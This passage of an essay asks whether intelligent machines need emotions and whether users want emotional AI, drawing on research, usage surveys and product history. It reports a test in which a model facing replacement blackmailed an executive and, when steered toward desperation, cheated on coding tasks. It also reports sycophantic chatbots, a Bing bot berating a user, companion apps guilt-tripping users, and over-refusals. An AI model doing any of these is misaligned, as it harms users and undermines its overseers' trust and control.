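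The estimate of insistence has to be quick, because a careful one would use up the attention that the filter protects. Quick estimates are sometimes wrong, so a demand that the nursemaid can do nothing about may keep passing the filter, each time taking her away from work she could do. Wright and Sloman call this state "perturbance". It emerges from interactions between parts of the program, and they consider it characteristic of many states that people call emotional. Wright, Sloman and Beaudoin (1996), in *Towards a Design-Based Analysis of Emotional Episodes*, applied the same approach to grief, in which thoughts of the dead person keep interrupting everything else.

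MINDER makes it plausible that a busy machine could get into something like worry. Boden called it the best example of a program that models emotion, though she said it covered only certain aspects of anxiety. But one program can't show that every good design for the same job would have this weakness, and an engineer who noticed it could add a routine that stops a demand the machine can't meet from coming back.

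Scheduling by itself is also very common in computers. During Apollo 11's descent to the Moon in July 1969, the guidance computer ran out of capacity, raised an alarm, dropped less important jobs and kept the ones needed for landing, but nobody would say that it panicked. If ranking and interrupting goals were enough for functional emotion, an intelligent machine would need it, but any ordinary operating system would have it too, including the one in Scaruffi's cash machine. Scaruffi means the kind of emotion that makes a secretary hard to deal with, and Simon's argument does not show that an intelligent machine needs that.

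### Patients who could not choose

In *Descartes' Error* (1994), the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio described patients with damage to the front of the brain who still did well on tests of memory, reasoning and general intelligence, but whose emotions had weakened and whose decisions had become terrible. The best known, whom he called Elliot, could analyse a choice at length without making it. According to an essay published by Edge, no formula settles whether to have pizza or a burrito, so people rely on a vague feeling of wanting one more than the other. Without that feeling, Elliot had trouble with even the simplest decisions.

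Damasio's group tested the idea with a card game. Players chose cards from four decks. Two paid $100 a card, but their penalties were so large that a player lost a net $250 for every ten cards. The other two paid $50 a card and had smaller penalties, so a player gained a net $250 for every ten cards. Healthy players gradually moved to the better decks, and their palms began to sweat before they chose from a bad one. The patients showed no such reaction and kept choosing from the bad decks.

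The game is less conclusive than it seems because the bad decks began with a run of wins, so players had to unlearn an early preference. In 2005 Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah rearranged the cards to remove this feature, and patients with the same kind of damage then did about as well as healthy people. The original patients may have had trouble changing their minds rather than lacking an emotional signal.

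Sloman's more basic objection was that damage to one part of the brain can impair two abilities even if neither depends on the other. For example, a flat battery silences a car's horn and stops the engine from starting, but the engine doesn't need the horn to start.

Even if Damasio was right about people, his patients show only that human brains use feelings to compare options. A machine also has to compare options, but it can use numbers and a rule for ties. One of Damasio's patients spent nearly half an hour weighing two dates for his next appointment. A scheduling program that takes the earlier date when neither is clearly better would finish immediately.

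According to Bownds (2017), the neuroscientist Luiz Pessoa thinks that the parts of the brain that process emotion are not neatly separate from those for reasoning, perception and action. Pessoa therefore recommends that engineers make the integration of emotion and cognition a key design principle, instead of adding an emotional component to a finished system. This may be good advice for building robots that act like humans, which is the goal he discusses. But the brain is only one example of a successful design, so machines built for other purposes may not need to copy its layout.

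### Machines that manage without

John McCarthy thought that engineers should leave human-like emotions out of robots. In a general introduction to AI, he doubted that anyone was serious about imitating all of the human mind's many peculiarities (McCarthy, 2007). In *Making Robots Conscious of their Mental States*, he argued that a robot would need to know a good deal about its own thinking, but would not need every feature of human consciousness (McCarthy, 1995).

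In his view, emotions influence people by changing which ideas come to mind. Anger, for example, brings up thoughts about its target and ways of attacking it. He thought engineers could build human-like emotions into a robot, but that this would take extra work beyond making it intelligent. He advised against doing so because people, starting with children, would treat a visibly sad, bored or angry robot as a person, and human society is complicated enough already.

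McCarthy's disagreement with Sloman and Croucher was smaller than he suggested. Neither McCarthy nor Sloman expected a chess program to develop emotions just by becoming clever enough. Sloman also said that a full range of human emotions, including things like nausea and being startled, would require a similar body or simulated feedback from one. He thought a disembodied intelligence could have, for instance, excited anticipation of a mathematical discovery and sorrow when it failed, but that feeling such emotions would take extra mechanisms for monitoring itself.

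Li and colleagues give AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, as an example of a capable system with no emotional mechanism. AlphaGo is a weak counterexample to Simon's claim because it had a single goal, its opponent waited for it to move, and nothing more urgent than the game could happen while it was playing.

AlphaGo is also a borderline case under some definitions of emotion. Yann LeCun says that machine emotions correspond to built-in costs and to the predictions of a "critic", a part of the system that learns to anticipate how well things will turn out. He therefore expects autonomous machines to have the equivalent of emotions. AlphaGo had a network that estimated the probability of winning from any position, which looks very much like a critic. So either AlphaGo had a faint equivalent of hope, or anticipating outcomes is not enough for emotion.

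Li and colleagues conclude that tools do not need emotion but that for an autonomous AGI living among people it is "likely indispensable". Their evidence for this is thin:

- Some robots with battery sensors move less and more cautiously as their power runs down, although nobody programmed them to be anxious. This is sensible behaviour, and an ordinary energy-saving rule could produce it.
- A memory network that stored an emotional value with each item scored 51.1 percent on one data set, against 46.1 percent without the values, and 89.3 against 80.0 percent on another. Both data sets test the recognition of emotion, where emotional values would be expected to help.
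- A robot with simulated emotions travelled at different speeds and took different times to finish than one without them, but a difference is not necessarily an improvement.

Their own assessment of the field lists no working system with artificial bodily needs, and none that combines emotion with memory, planning and learning in an open environment.

By emotion they mean "a controlled internal drive and value-evaluation system", with limits on its strength and a way to switch it off, which is also far from a bad-tempered secretary. It might make a machine change its strategy after repeated failure, as frustration can in people. They report a concern that a machine with negative emotions might attend to those before its task, which is close to Scaruffi's complaint. That is a reason to design such machines carefully, but it shows only that some machines with emotion would be annoying, not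 that every intelligent machine would be.

### Braga and Logan against the AGI researchers

Scaruffi thinks that real intelligence would bring emotions with it. Adriana Braga and Robert Logan also linked the two, but argued in 2017 that computers cannot be generally intelligent because they cannot have emotions or other human traits such as imagination and humour. They drew a comparison with pictures, in which we see a figure only against a background. In their view, calculation is the figure, and emotion is a large part of the background that gives it meaning.

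In their reply, *Conceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Singularity*, Wang, Liu and Dougherty agreed that an AGI would need all the traits on Braga and Logan's list. They denied that computers cannot have them, and gave their own system, NARS, as an example of a machine with a simple form of emotion. For each statement it considers, NARS can store a truth value, which summarises the evidence so far, and a desire value, which records how far its goals favour the statement being true. The closer the two values are, the more "satisfied" the system is on that matter. One simple measure with this property would be

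satisfaction = 1 − |truth value − desire value|

If NARS desires a charged battery to degree 0.9 and the evidence that the battery is charged is 0.8, its satisfaction is 0.9. If the evidence falls to 0.1, its satisfaction falls to 0.2. NARS also keeps a running total of its satisfaction on recent tasks, which serves as a sort of mood. It gives more attention to events connected with strong satisfaction or dissatisfaction, and it gives more resources to new tasks when its mood is good.

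That last feature gives Scaruffi some support, because a system that accepts new work more readily in a good mood is a little like his secretary. However, the researchers chose to include it and could remove or weaken it. His point about motives is harder to dismiss, because NARS derives new goals from the ones its users give it, and a derived goal can become strong enough to suppress the original. Wang, Liu and Dougherty connect this with creativity, but admit that it makes the system harder to keep working for human interests. Even a machine that was always calm could therefore be difficult to deal with, because it could have goals of its own.

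Braga and Logan could object that satisfaction in NARS is just a number with an emotional name. Wang, Liu and Dougherty expected the objection that such emotions are fake, and answered that "emotion" can have a broader meaning that keeps the function and leaves out the biology, just as "vision" applies to both fish and people although they see differently. This is reasonable for functional emotion, but it lowers the standard a machine has to meet. Braga and Logan are wrong that computers can't have emotion if the word means only what a number in NARS can do. If it means what a grieving person goes through, NARS is not a counterexample, but Braga and Logan would still have to show that general intelligence requires such emotion, and a list of human traits doesn't show that. NARS still lacked imagination, aesthetics and humour in 2018.

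### Emotion inside language models

Researchers have found representations of emotion inside language models, although nobody designed an emotional mechanism for them. While a model processes text, its state at any point is a long list of numbers, h. Averaging these lists over many passages about frightened people and subtracting the average for other passages gives a vector v that roughly stands for fear. The product h · v measures how strongly the state represents fear. Replacing h with h + αv strengthens that representation if α is positive and weakens it if α is negative.

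In 2025 Ala Tak and colleagues studied how models infer what someone felt from a description of an event, and found that the relevant information was concentrated in particular parts of the network. When they altered a model's representation of how pleasant the event was or who was responsible for it, the model's answers changed in the directions that psychological theory predicts. Later that year Chenxi Wang and colleagues traced the components that give a model's writing its emotional tone. They could make the model express a chosen emotion more than 99 percent of the time by adjusting those components directly. Both experiments concern recognising or expressing emotion, which a machine could do without having functional emotions of its own.

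In April 2026, Nicholas Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic reported that they had looked for functional emotion in one of the company's models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found vectors for 171 emotion words, from "happy" and "afraid" to "brooding". The vectors responded to meaning as well as vocabulary. When a user mentioned taking a painkiller, the "afraid" vector grew stronger as the researchers raised the stated dose to dangerous levels.

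The researchers then altered the vectors during a test in which the model acted as an email assistant for a fictional company. It read that it would soon be replaced and that the executive responsible was having an affair. An early version of the model blackmailed him in 22 percent of trials. Strengthening the "desperate" vector roughly tripled that rate, while strengthening "calm" almost eliminated the blackmail. In programming tasks that the model could not complete honestly, strengthening "desperate" also increased cheating, sometimes without any sign of emotion in what the model wrote.

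So at least one capable system has internal states that influence its choices somewhat as emotions influence ours. This is better evidence for functional emotion in a general system than anything in MINDER or NARS, because nobody deliberately built the states in. Expressed emotion is also a poor guide to functional emotion, since a model in a "desperate" state can cheat while its prose stays calm.

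But it does not establish that intelligence requires such states. Language models learn from human writing, and predicting what an angry customer will write next is easier with some representation of anger. A general machine that learned in another way might have nothing similar. The vectors also differ from moods, such as the anger that Scaruffi's secretary could feel all day. They mostly reflect the emotion relevant to the passage the model is reading or writing, which may be a fictional character's, rather than a lasting state of the model. Training after the initial learning from text changed which emotions were prominent, so developers have some control over them.

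The experiments also don't settle whether the model feels anything, as the researchers acknowledge. A novelist can describe terror without being terrified, and the model uses the same "afraid" vector for a character's fear as for a user's overdose. The changes in behaviour prove that the vector influences what the model does, but it could do so without the model feeling anything. Some philosophers hold that fear is any state that controls behaviour the way fear does, and they might accept that the model has a little of it. Others think that feeling requires a living body. Both groups can accept every measurement in the Anthropic study, so more measurements of the same kind will not decide between them.

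## Whether users want machines that express emotion

People can decide whether they like dealing with a machine without knowing whether it feels anything. Sandis and Harper (2017), in *We don't want AI that can understand us*, predict that nobody would like dealing with a machine that understood people as people understand each other. They argue that assistants such as Alexa are useful partly because neither side can have a grievance against the other. Users may get angry with a machine, but their anger is misplaced because the machine cannot care about them. An assistant with human understanding could also misunderstand its user, and so come to resent or blame them. They write that only a masochist would want an assistant that could fall out with her, go on strike or refuse to update its software.

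Sandis and Harper ask readers to imagine honeybees, which tell one another where food is, growing jealous and questioning each other's motives. A satnav might likewise bicker over the route like an unhappy couple on holiday. These examples are good reasons to keep resentment out of a satnav, but not understanding. A satnav would be more useful if it understood that a driver avoids winding roads because their daughter gets carsick, and it could understand this without bickering. Sandis and Harper partly accept this, since they want assistants to be as sensitive as possible to the context of our words.

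The claim that users don't want emotional machines therefore needs splitting into separate questions:

- Do users want a machine that recognises what they are feeling and takes it into account?
- Do they want one that sounds warm?
- Do they want one with moods of its own, which might refuse to help because it is offended?

Sandis and Harper's argument is mostly about moods, and they cite no data on users. Hundreds of millions of people have started talking to chatbots since 2017, so there is now evidence on all three.

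### How much emotional conversation there is

For Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, a language model sorted a sample of ChatGPT messages by topic. Only 1.9 percent were about relationships and personal reflection. United Nations University adds from the same study that 0.4 percent involved games or role-play. But these are small shares of a very large total. According to Silicon Canals, 700 million people a week were sending about 18 billion messages by July 2025, so the weekly number about relationships and reflection was roughly

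0.019 × 18 billion ≈ 340 million

That averages one message per user every two weeks, but the senders could be many or few. If each sender wrote one such message a week, there would be 340 million senders, nearly half of all users. If each wrote 100, there would be 3.4 million, or about one user in 200. The share of messages on a topic also doesn't measure how much the topic matters to users. A woman who sends 300 messages about spreadsheets and three about her divorce may care more about the messages on her divorce.

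Researchers can count users only if they have complete chat histories from known people. Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) collected such histories from 300 people in the United States and four European countries for *Bowling with ChatGPT*. A language model labeled each message and reply according to whether the person was treating ChatGPT as an assistant, an advisor or a companion. By mid-2025, nearly 70 percent of participants treated it as a companion at least once a month, up from about 40 percent in May 2024, but these exchanges made up only 9.1 percent of the average participant's use. Participants needed at least 100 conversations to qualify, so they used ChatGPT more than most people do. The model's labels matched human judgment only 72 percent of the time.

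Karnam and colleagues found that companion use made up 14.2 percent of all participants' exchanges pooled over the whole period. That is well above the average participant's share, even in mid-2025, which suggests that the heaviest users are also the most likely to treat ChatGPT as a companion. A joint study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had also found that emotional use was concentrated in a small group.

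Figures from other studies seem inconsistent because the researchers counted different things. Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) covers conversations that adults started because of an emotional or psychological need, including requests for coaching. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) covers people asking what they should do in their own lives, including questions about careers and money. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, studied 202,590 conversations from 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and classed a conversation as "expressing" if the user mostly shared emotions, statements or reflections.

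| Source | What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Chatterji and colleagues | ChatGPT messages about relationships and personal reflection | 1.9% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Claude conversations started out of emotional need | 2.9% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Claude conversations for companionship or role-play | Under 0.5% |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Claude conversations seeking personal guidance | About 6% |
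| Karnam and colleagues | ChatGPT exchanges that treat it as a companion | 14.2% |
| Roy Chowdhury and Garimella | ChatGPT conversations that are mainly "expressing", by the end of the study | About 20% |

The rise from 2.9 to 6 percent at Anthropic is therefore not a doubling of emotional use. People also use Claude mainly for work, and Anthropic trains it to discourage romantic role-play, so the low figures partly reflect what the product allows. The 20 percent figure, by contrast, may overstate emotional use, because a greeting or a remark can count as expression without being emotional.

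The growth that Roy Chowdhury and Garimella report is harder to dismiss. They compared the first three active months of 449 users with the last three, typically 20 months apart, and found that the expressing share rose by 13.7 percentage points. It rose for 81 percent of users, so newcomers with different habits can't account for the growth. The participants did small paid jobs online and may not be typical of their countries.

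### Being understood

One of the two researchers read 400 of these expressive conversations, 100 from each country. Nearly all contained a request as well as emotion, and the personal details made a specific answer possible. A Nigerian user had paid a huge sum to an online seller who had stopped responding, and asked what to do. Someone in India described a long-distance relationship at length and then asked whether the age gap would be acceptable there. A topic classifier might file the Nigerian user's message under shopping, but a reply that gave the refund procedure and missed the user's panic would be poor.

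Machines can be good at this kind of recognition. In a 2024 experiment by Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak, people described a difficult situation and received a reply written by either a person or an AI. The AI identified their emotions more accurately, and its replies made them feel more heard. But the same reply made people feel less heard when the researchers told them it came from an AI. Matan Rubin and colleagues found a similar effect in 2025, and some of their participants chose to wait for a human reply rather than get an AI's immediately.

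People who choose to tell a chatbot how they feel may not want their employer to use a camera to detect when they look bored. Since February 2025, the European Union has banned most systems that infer emotions from faces, voices or other bodily data at work and in schools.

Users do want machines to recognize their emotions, as long as it helps with something they have asked for. Most of the evidence is indirect, because the researchers watched people disclose feelings and did not ask whether they wanted the machine to notice. But it's hard to see why someone would tell a machine they are frightened if they wanted it to ignore that.

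### Cheerful bots and customer service

Scaruffi argues that people prefer dumb machines to moody intelligent ones. He claims that most customers, in most cases, prefer automated support to a human being, and he thinks most of us would rather press digits on a keypad than listen to an operator ask how we are. He gives no data, and surveys support him only in part. Gartner, a research firm, surveyed 5,728 customers in December 2023, and 64 percent said they would prefer companies not to use AI in customer service. The most common worry was that AI would make it harder to reach a person. But Matthew Dixon and colleagues reported in 2017 that 81 percent of customers try to solve a problem themselves before they contact anyone.

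The two results are compatible. A customer may prefer a machine for withdrawing cash but want a person when the machine keeps her card. Scaruffi is probably right about routine transactions, which were his main example, but people usually call customer support because something routine has gone wrong. Some of the dislike of bots may also be out of date, since many of those that customers had used by 2023 were bad.

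Users may want a person for reasons other than emotion, for example because a person may have the authority to bend a rule. Margaret Boden wrote in her Project Syndicate article that automated phone menus annoy us both because we can't get the answer we need and because we can't express our feelings to someone who might share them.

Elizabeth Han, Dezhi Yin and Han Zhang tested warmth separately from these other advantages in experiments published in 2023. Participants chatted with a service agent about an imaginary problem. The researchers varied whether they presented the agent as a person or an AI, and whether its messages expressed positive emotion. Cheerful messages improved participants' opinion of the service less when they thought the agent was an AI. The messages lifted their mood but also clashed with their expectation that machines don't have feelings. People who expected a friendly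 relationship with a service agent responded better to a cheerful AI than those who expected only a transaction.

A humanlike manner is riskier when users are angry. In a 2022 study, Cammy Crolic and colleagues analysed chatbot sessions at a telecommunications company and ran experiments. Customers who arrived angry were less satisfied when the chatbot seemed more human, because they expected more of it and were disappointed. The humanlike manner did not reduce satisfaction among calm customers.

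Expressing emotion can sometimes make up for a robot's slowness. Li and colleagues describe an experiment by Adriana Hamacher and colleagues in which robots helped users make an omelette. Users rated a robot that apologised and showed emotion as more personable than a neutral one, though the task took significantly longer. In an emergency, such as a call for an ambulance, people would presumably prefer the faster machine.

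### Companion apps

Companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI offer emotional warmth as their main product. Appfigures, a company that tracks app stores, counted 220 million downloads of such apps by July 2025 and $221 million in lifetime spending, or about a dollar per download. Many people were curious enough to try one, though some may have downloaded several, and few can have paid much. Some of those who keep using the apps become strongly attached. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella cite research in which users of a companion product experienced its loss as bereavement.

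The best-known survey is Common Sense Media's *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025), which polled a representative sample of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17. According to CSBA's *Report explains how and why teens are using AI companions*, 72 percent had used an AI companion and 52 percent used one at least a few times a month, but only 13 percent used one every day.

The headline figure depends on a broad definition of "companion". Common Sense Media told respondents that a companion was something to talk to about their day or their feelings, or to role-play with. ChatGPT or Claude could count if they used it that way, but homework helpers did not. Even so, Michael Robb, who worked on the survey, told Education Week that the result was so high that he wondered whether some teenagers had included ordinary chatbot use. Such use is common, with 86 percent of children aged 9 to 17 using AI of some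 kind in a later survey by Common Sense Media (2026).

Nearly half of the teenagers in the 2025 survey saw AI companions as tools rather than friends, and Michigan Public's *Most teens have used AI to flirt and chat* (2025) reports that most still preferred human interaction. But a third had chosen an AI over a person for a serious conversation. Many American teenagers therefore try companions out of curiosity, and a substantial minority use them for more than that, but the survey doesn't show that most want an artificial friend.

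### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, an older model known for its warm manner, from ChatGPT. So many paying customers objected that the company reversed its decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* (2026). In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o on 13 February after all. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that users were planning protests at OpenAI's headquarters and in other cities. The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) called the decision a "calculated breach of trust". About 21,000 people signed a petition to bring the model back, according to Briefly's *More than 20,000 sign a petition for OpenAI to resurrect GPT-4o*.

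OpenAI (2026) justified the retirement by saying that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. It gave no head count. ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users in July 2025, and 0.1 percent of them would be 700,000 people, but the number of daily users would be smaller. The signatures equal 3 percent of that 700,000 and 0.003 percent of the weekly users.

The protests are good evidence that some people care a great deal, but weak evidence of how many do. Users who were losing something they loved had a reason to organise, while those who preferred GPT-5's manner or never noticed a difference did not. The protesters also had mixed motives. Some had built creative work or accessibility tools around the model, and others objected to getting two weeks' notice.

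The 0.1 percent figure is also a poor guide to what most users want. After August 2025, only paying subscribers could choose GPT-4o. If one user in 20 paid, 0.1 percent of all users would be 2 percent of those who could choose it. By then users could also get warmth in other ways, since OpenAI had used the complaints to shape GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and had added a "Friendly" style and separate controls for warmth and enthusiasm. OpenAI would have had little reason to build these controls if all its users wanted the same tone.

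Much of the increase in ChatGPT's humanlike language seems to come from OpenAI rather than from users. Karnam and colleagues found that the share of replies with humanlike language, such as "I am glad", rose from about 30 percent to 60 percent after mid-2024, while the share of users' messages that addressed ChatGPT like a person stayed between 20 and 30 percent. Their measure of humanlike language is crude, because it counts any reply in which the model calls itself "I".

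Making models warmer may also make them less accurate. In 2025 Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Sofie Hafner and Luc Rocher trained five language models to give warmer, more empathetic replies, then tested them on factual questions, false claims and medical knowledge. The warm versions were more likely to be wrong, by 7.4 percentage points on average. The gap grew to about 12 points when the user's message expressed sadness, and the warm models agreed more often with users' mistaken beliefs. Models trained in the same way to be cold generally did not get worse, so the training alone did not cause the errors. But the experiment tested only one way of adding warmth, and a developer who rewarded warmth and accuracy together might avoid much of the loss in accuracy.

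Many users want warmth, and a few want it badly, but there is no good evidence that most want as much as they can get. Warmth matters more in a conversation about grief than in one about a missing parcel. Scaruffi's wish for "heartless robots" fits people who want a quick transaction, but it does not describe everyone.

### Machines with moods

In February 2023, Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine that briefly behaved like Sandis and Harper's quarrelsome assistant. When one user asked where to see a new film, it insisted that the film wasn't out yet because the year was still 2022. When he corrected it, the chatbot accused him of behaving badly and asked for an apology. Microsoft soon limited conversations to five exchanges. Some users were sorry because they had found the outbursts fascinating, but few people would choose a chatbot that argues with them when they look up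 cinema times.

Some people do want machines to express moods as entertainment. In July 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI released Ani, an animated companion whose instructions reportedly described her as extremely jealous. Ani's users can enjoy a performance of jealousy with few of its consequences, since they can close the app whenever they like. Like readers who enjoy a jealous character in a novel, they may not want the same trait in someone they hire.

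A show of emotion can still be unpleasant when the machine seems to want something. At the end of Hamacher's omelette experiment, the expressive robot asked participants whether it had got the job of kitchen assistant. Many looked uncomfortable, one complained of emotional blackmail, and another lied to the robot. Julian De Freitas and colleagues found similar behaviour in popular companion apps in 2025. In more than a third of the 1,200 farewells they examined, the app responded with guilt, neediness or some other pressure to stay. In their experiments, such replies increased people's activity after saying goodbye by up to 14 times, but people stayed out of curiosity and anger rather than enjoyment.

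Refusals annoy users even when they have nothing to do with mood. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o, it also promised to reduce "unnecessary refusals and overly cautious or preachy responses", which users had complained about. Anthropic found that in supportive conversations Claude resisted a request less than 10 percent of the time, usually for safety reasons, such as when a user wanted dangerous weight-loss advice. Users can at least understand the reason for such a refusal. An assistant would be much less useful if one user's rudeness could make it refuse the next user a request it had previously accepted.

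Sandis and Harper are therefore probably right about moods in tools. The evidence is thin because nobody has sold a capable assistant that really withholds its work out of resentment, but that may be because companies expect nobody to buy one. Existing demand is for fictional moods that the user controls.

### Liking a machine and benefiting from it

Users may like something that is bad for them. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that testers had seemed to like. It flattered people so much that OpenAI withdrew it within days, calling its answers overly supportive and disingenuous.

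Myra Cheng and colleagues ran two experiments that year with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot. Participants whose chatbot took their side became surer that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers higher and were more willing to use it again. A company that trained its models only on users' ratings would therefore be training them to take users' sides.

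Users can prompt the flattery themselves. Anthropic used a language model to look for sycophancy (excessive agreement and praise) in conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance. Claude was sycophantic in 9 percent of these conversations overall but in 25 percent of those about relationships, where it had heard only one side. People also pushed back most often in relationship conversations, in 21 percent of them. Across all subjects, Claude was sycophantic in 18 percent of conversations where the user pushed back and 9 percent of those where the user didn't. Anthropic then trained newer models on invented relationship problems. One of these, Claude Opus 4.7, was sycophantic about half as often as its predecessor on relationship questions in a difficult test.

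A user may be better off with a machine that can disagree and hold its ground, even though she would enjoy it less at the time. But the machine can do that without taking offence, just as a good doctor tells a patient to stop smoking whether or not the patient has been polite.

OpenAI and MIT ran the largest trial of how emotional use affects people. For four weeks in late 2024, 981 adults used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or free conversation. People who used ChatGPT more ended the trial lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people. But participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. The results for voice are more reliable because the researchers assigned the voices at random. With light use,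 people who had a voice did somewhat better than those who typed, but the advantage shrank with heavy use, especially for the neutral voice. So the trial gives no reason to think that an expressive voice was worse for people than a neutral one.

Short conversations can help. In other experiments, De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, at least for a while. Anthropic found that people's messages to Claude became slightly more positive during supportive conversations. The company admits that part of this change may be an artefact, because people tend to begin by describing the problem. It had not studied whether users came to depend on Claude.

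### Companions for the elderly

Sandis and Harper allow one possible exception to their rule. We might want a companion for an elderly person to have real understanding because, as Boden warned, people could become deeply attached to a care robot that cannot care about them.

In Project Syndicate, Boden welcomed some machines in this role, such as robots that fetch food from the fridge and software that entertains a lonely person or alerts a doctor. But she worried about conversations on painful or happy memories. A machine might say "I'm sorry you're sad about that", but she held that the words would be literally meaningless. She thought they might comfort someone with dementia but would diminish that person's dignity. She would rather give human carers more respect and better pay, though she suspected this was wishful thinking.

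She also predicted that AI would never match an appropriate human response. Yin's experiment suggests that it can in wording, but better wording does not answer her point about meaning. The sociologist Sherry Turkle makes a similar point when she says that emotional robots offer "companionship without friendship", a phrase that Li and colleagues quote. How much this matters depends on whether the person is deceived and whether they would otherwise have human company.

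A trial of Paro, a furry robotic seal that moves and makes sounds when stroked, suggests modest benefits for people with dementia. In 2017 Wendy Moyle and colleagues published results for 415 people in 28 Australian care homes. Some had sessions with Paro, some had the same seal switched off, as a soft toy, and others had their usual care. Paro improved mood and reduced agitation more than usual care did, but it was better than the switched-off seal only at getting people to engage with it.

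Sandis and Harper's exception also has a problem. A companion that really cared about an old man would need to feel emotion, and nobody knows how to build a machine that does, or even how to detect one. If somebody did build one, it could be hurt when he insulted it or forgot its name, and he would then have the resentful assistant they warned about. A machine that recognises his sadness, speaks kindly and never tires of the same story seems a better choice, provided he or his family know that it has no feelings.

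Governments have begun to limit such products, and the reminders they require suggest that some users want to keep talking. China's rules on humanlike AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. A draft that the country's internet regulator published in December 2025 covered services that imitate a human personality and engage users emotionally. It required providers to watch for signs of dependence, to remind people to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and to get a guardian's consent before offering emotional companionship to children. It also barred providers from imitating an elderly user's relatives. Shortly before the rules took effect, the South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable humanlike agents that users had customised. California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires operators to remind users they know are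 children, at least every three hours, that the chatbot is not human.

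## Who needs human-level AI, and for what

A lonely man in a care home wants company, and a machine could give him some without being able to do his neighbour's accounts. Other purposes may demand more. Anyone who claims that people need human-level AGI should be able to answer three questions:

1. What purpose would it serve?
2. What is the best way to serve that purpose without it?
3. How much would full generality add, and at what extra cost?

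It is fairer to compare AGI with skilled people who use today's general models and narrow tools than with having no machine at all, as enthusiasts tend to do, or with a perfect set of special-purpose tools that nobody has built, as critics tend to do.

### Curing a disease

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggests asking how much a task would benefit from more intelligence. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from hiring more pilots, and some problems may likewise gain little from a cleverer machine. He thinks biology would gain a lot. Scientists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. Amodei infers that someone could make hundreds of discoveries by connecting what is already known. He guesses that powerful AI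 could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast, fitting 50 to 100 years of progress into five or ten.

Biologists already have good alternatives to AGI, including AlphaFold for predicting the shapes of proteins and general models for reading papers and writing programs. An AGI would also do the rest of a biologist's job, such as choosing which question to pursue, designing the experiments and inventing new ways to measure things.

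Suppose finding a treatment takes six years of thinking and eight years of experiments and trials. If existing tools make half of the thinking ten times as fast, the total is 3 + 0.3 + 8 = 11.3 years. An AGI that made all of the thinking ten times as fast would reduce the total to 0.6 + 8 = 8.6 years. The 2.7 years saved would matter a great deal to anyone with the disease, but the experiments and trials would still take eight years, however fast the AGI could think.

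Amodei accepts that experiments take time, but replies that trials are slow mainly because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect any benefit. If better drugs needed only two years of experiments and trials, the total would be 5.3 years with tools and 2.6 with AGI, about half as long. The case for AGI in medicine therefore depends on a guess about how quickly people can test what a machine proposes.

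Amodei's machine is also well above human level by most standards, since he describes it as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". A machine that matched the average adult would not cure any diseases. Not every breakthrough in biology needs a general machine, since Amodei counts AlphaFold as a breakthrough and calls it a narrow tool.

### Automating an office

Most jobs combine many tasks. In *The Turing Trap*, Brynjolfsson (2022) gives the example of a radiologist. AI might read mammograms better than she does, but her job includes 26 other tasks, such as comforting a worried patient. When he and two colleagues examined 950 occupations, they found none in which machine learning could do every task. General models can now do many more of these tasks than when he wrote, but people still have to do the rest.

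Whether the work that present models cannot do justifies an AGI depends on how much of it there is. Suppose an insurance office has 100 claims handlers, and present models could take over 90 percent of their hours. The office would still need ten handlers. An AGI could save at most those ten salaries, a tenth of the original wage bill, so the office would have no reason to buy one that cost more.

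The sum looks different for an organisation that wants far more output. If machines do a share f of the work and take up none of the staff's time, each person's output rises by a factor of

1/(1 − f)

When 90 percent of the work is automated, the same staff can produce 10 times as much. At 99 percent they can produce 100 times as much, and at 100 percent the number of staff no longer limits output. An insurer has only a limited number of claims to settle, but a company that wanted a hundred times as much research would still need ten times its present staff at 90 percent automation, and it might not find them. Full generality is therefore most valuable for work that people would use in almost unlimited amounts.

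### What customers pay for

More than 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT every week and more than 100 million pay for it, according to OpenAI figures in Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in November 2023, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026).

Revenue has grown quickly too. Anthropic had to publish its accounts before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (Financial Express, 2026) gives the company's results up to June, and *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) adds the next three months. US rules require an auditor to check the annual accounts in such a prospectus, but not the quarterly ones. OpenAI is still private, so its figures come from briefings and leaks.

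| Company and period | Revenue | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | $41 million | Annual accounts |
| Anthropic, 2024 | $386 million | Annual accounts |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.59 billion | Annual accounts |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | Interim accounts |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $17 billion | Interim accounts |
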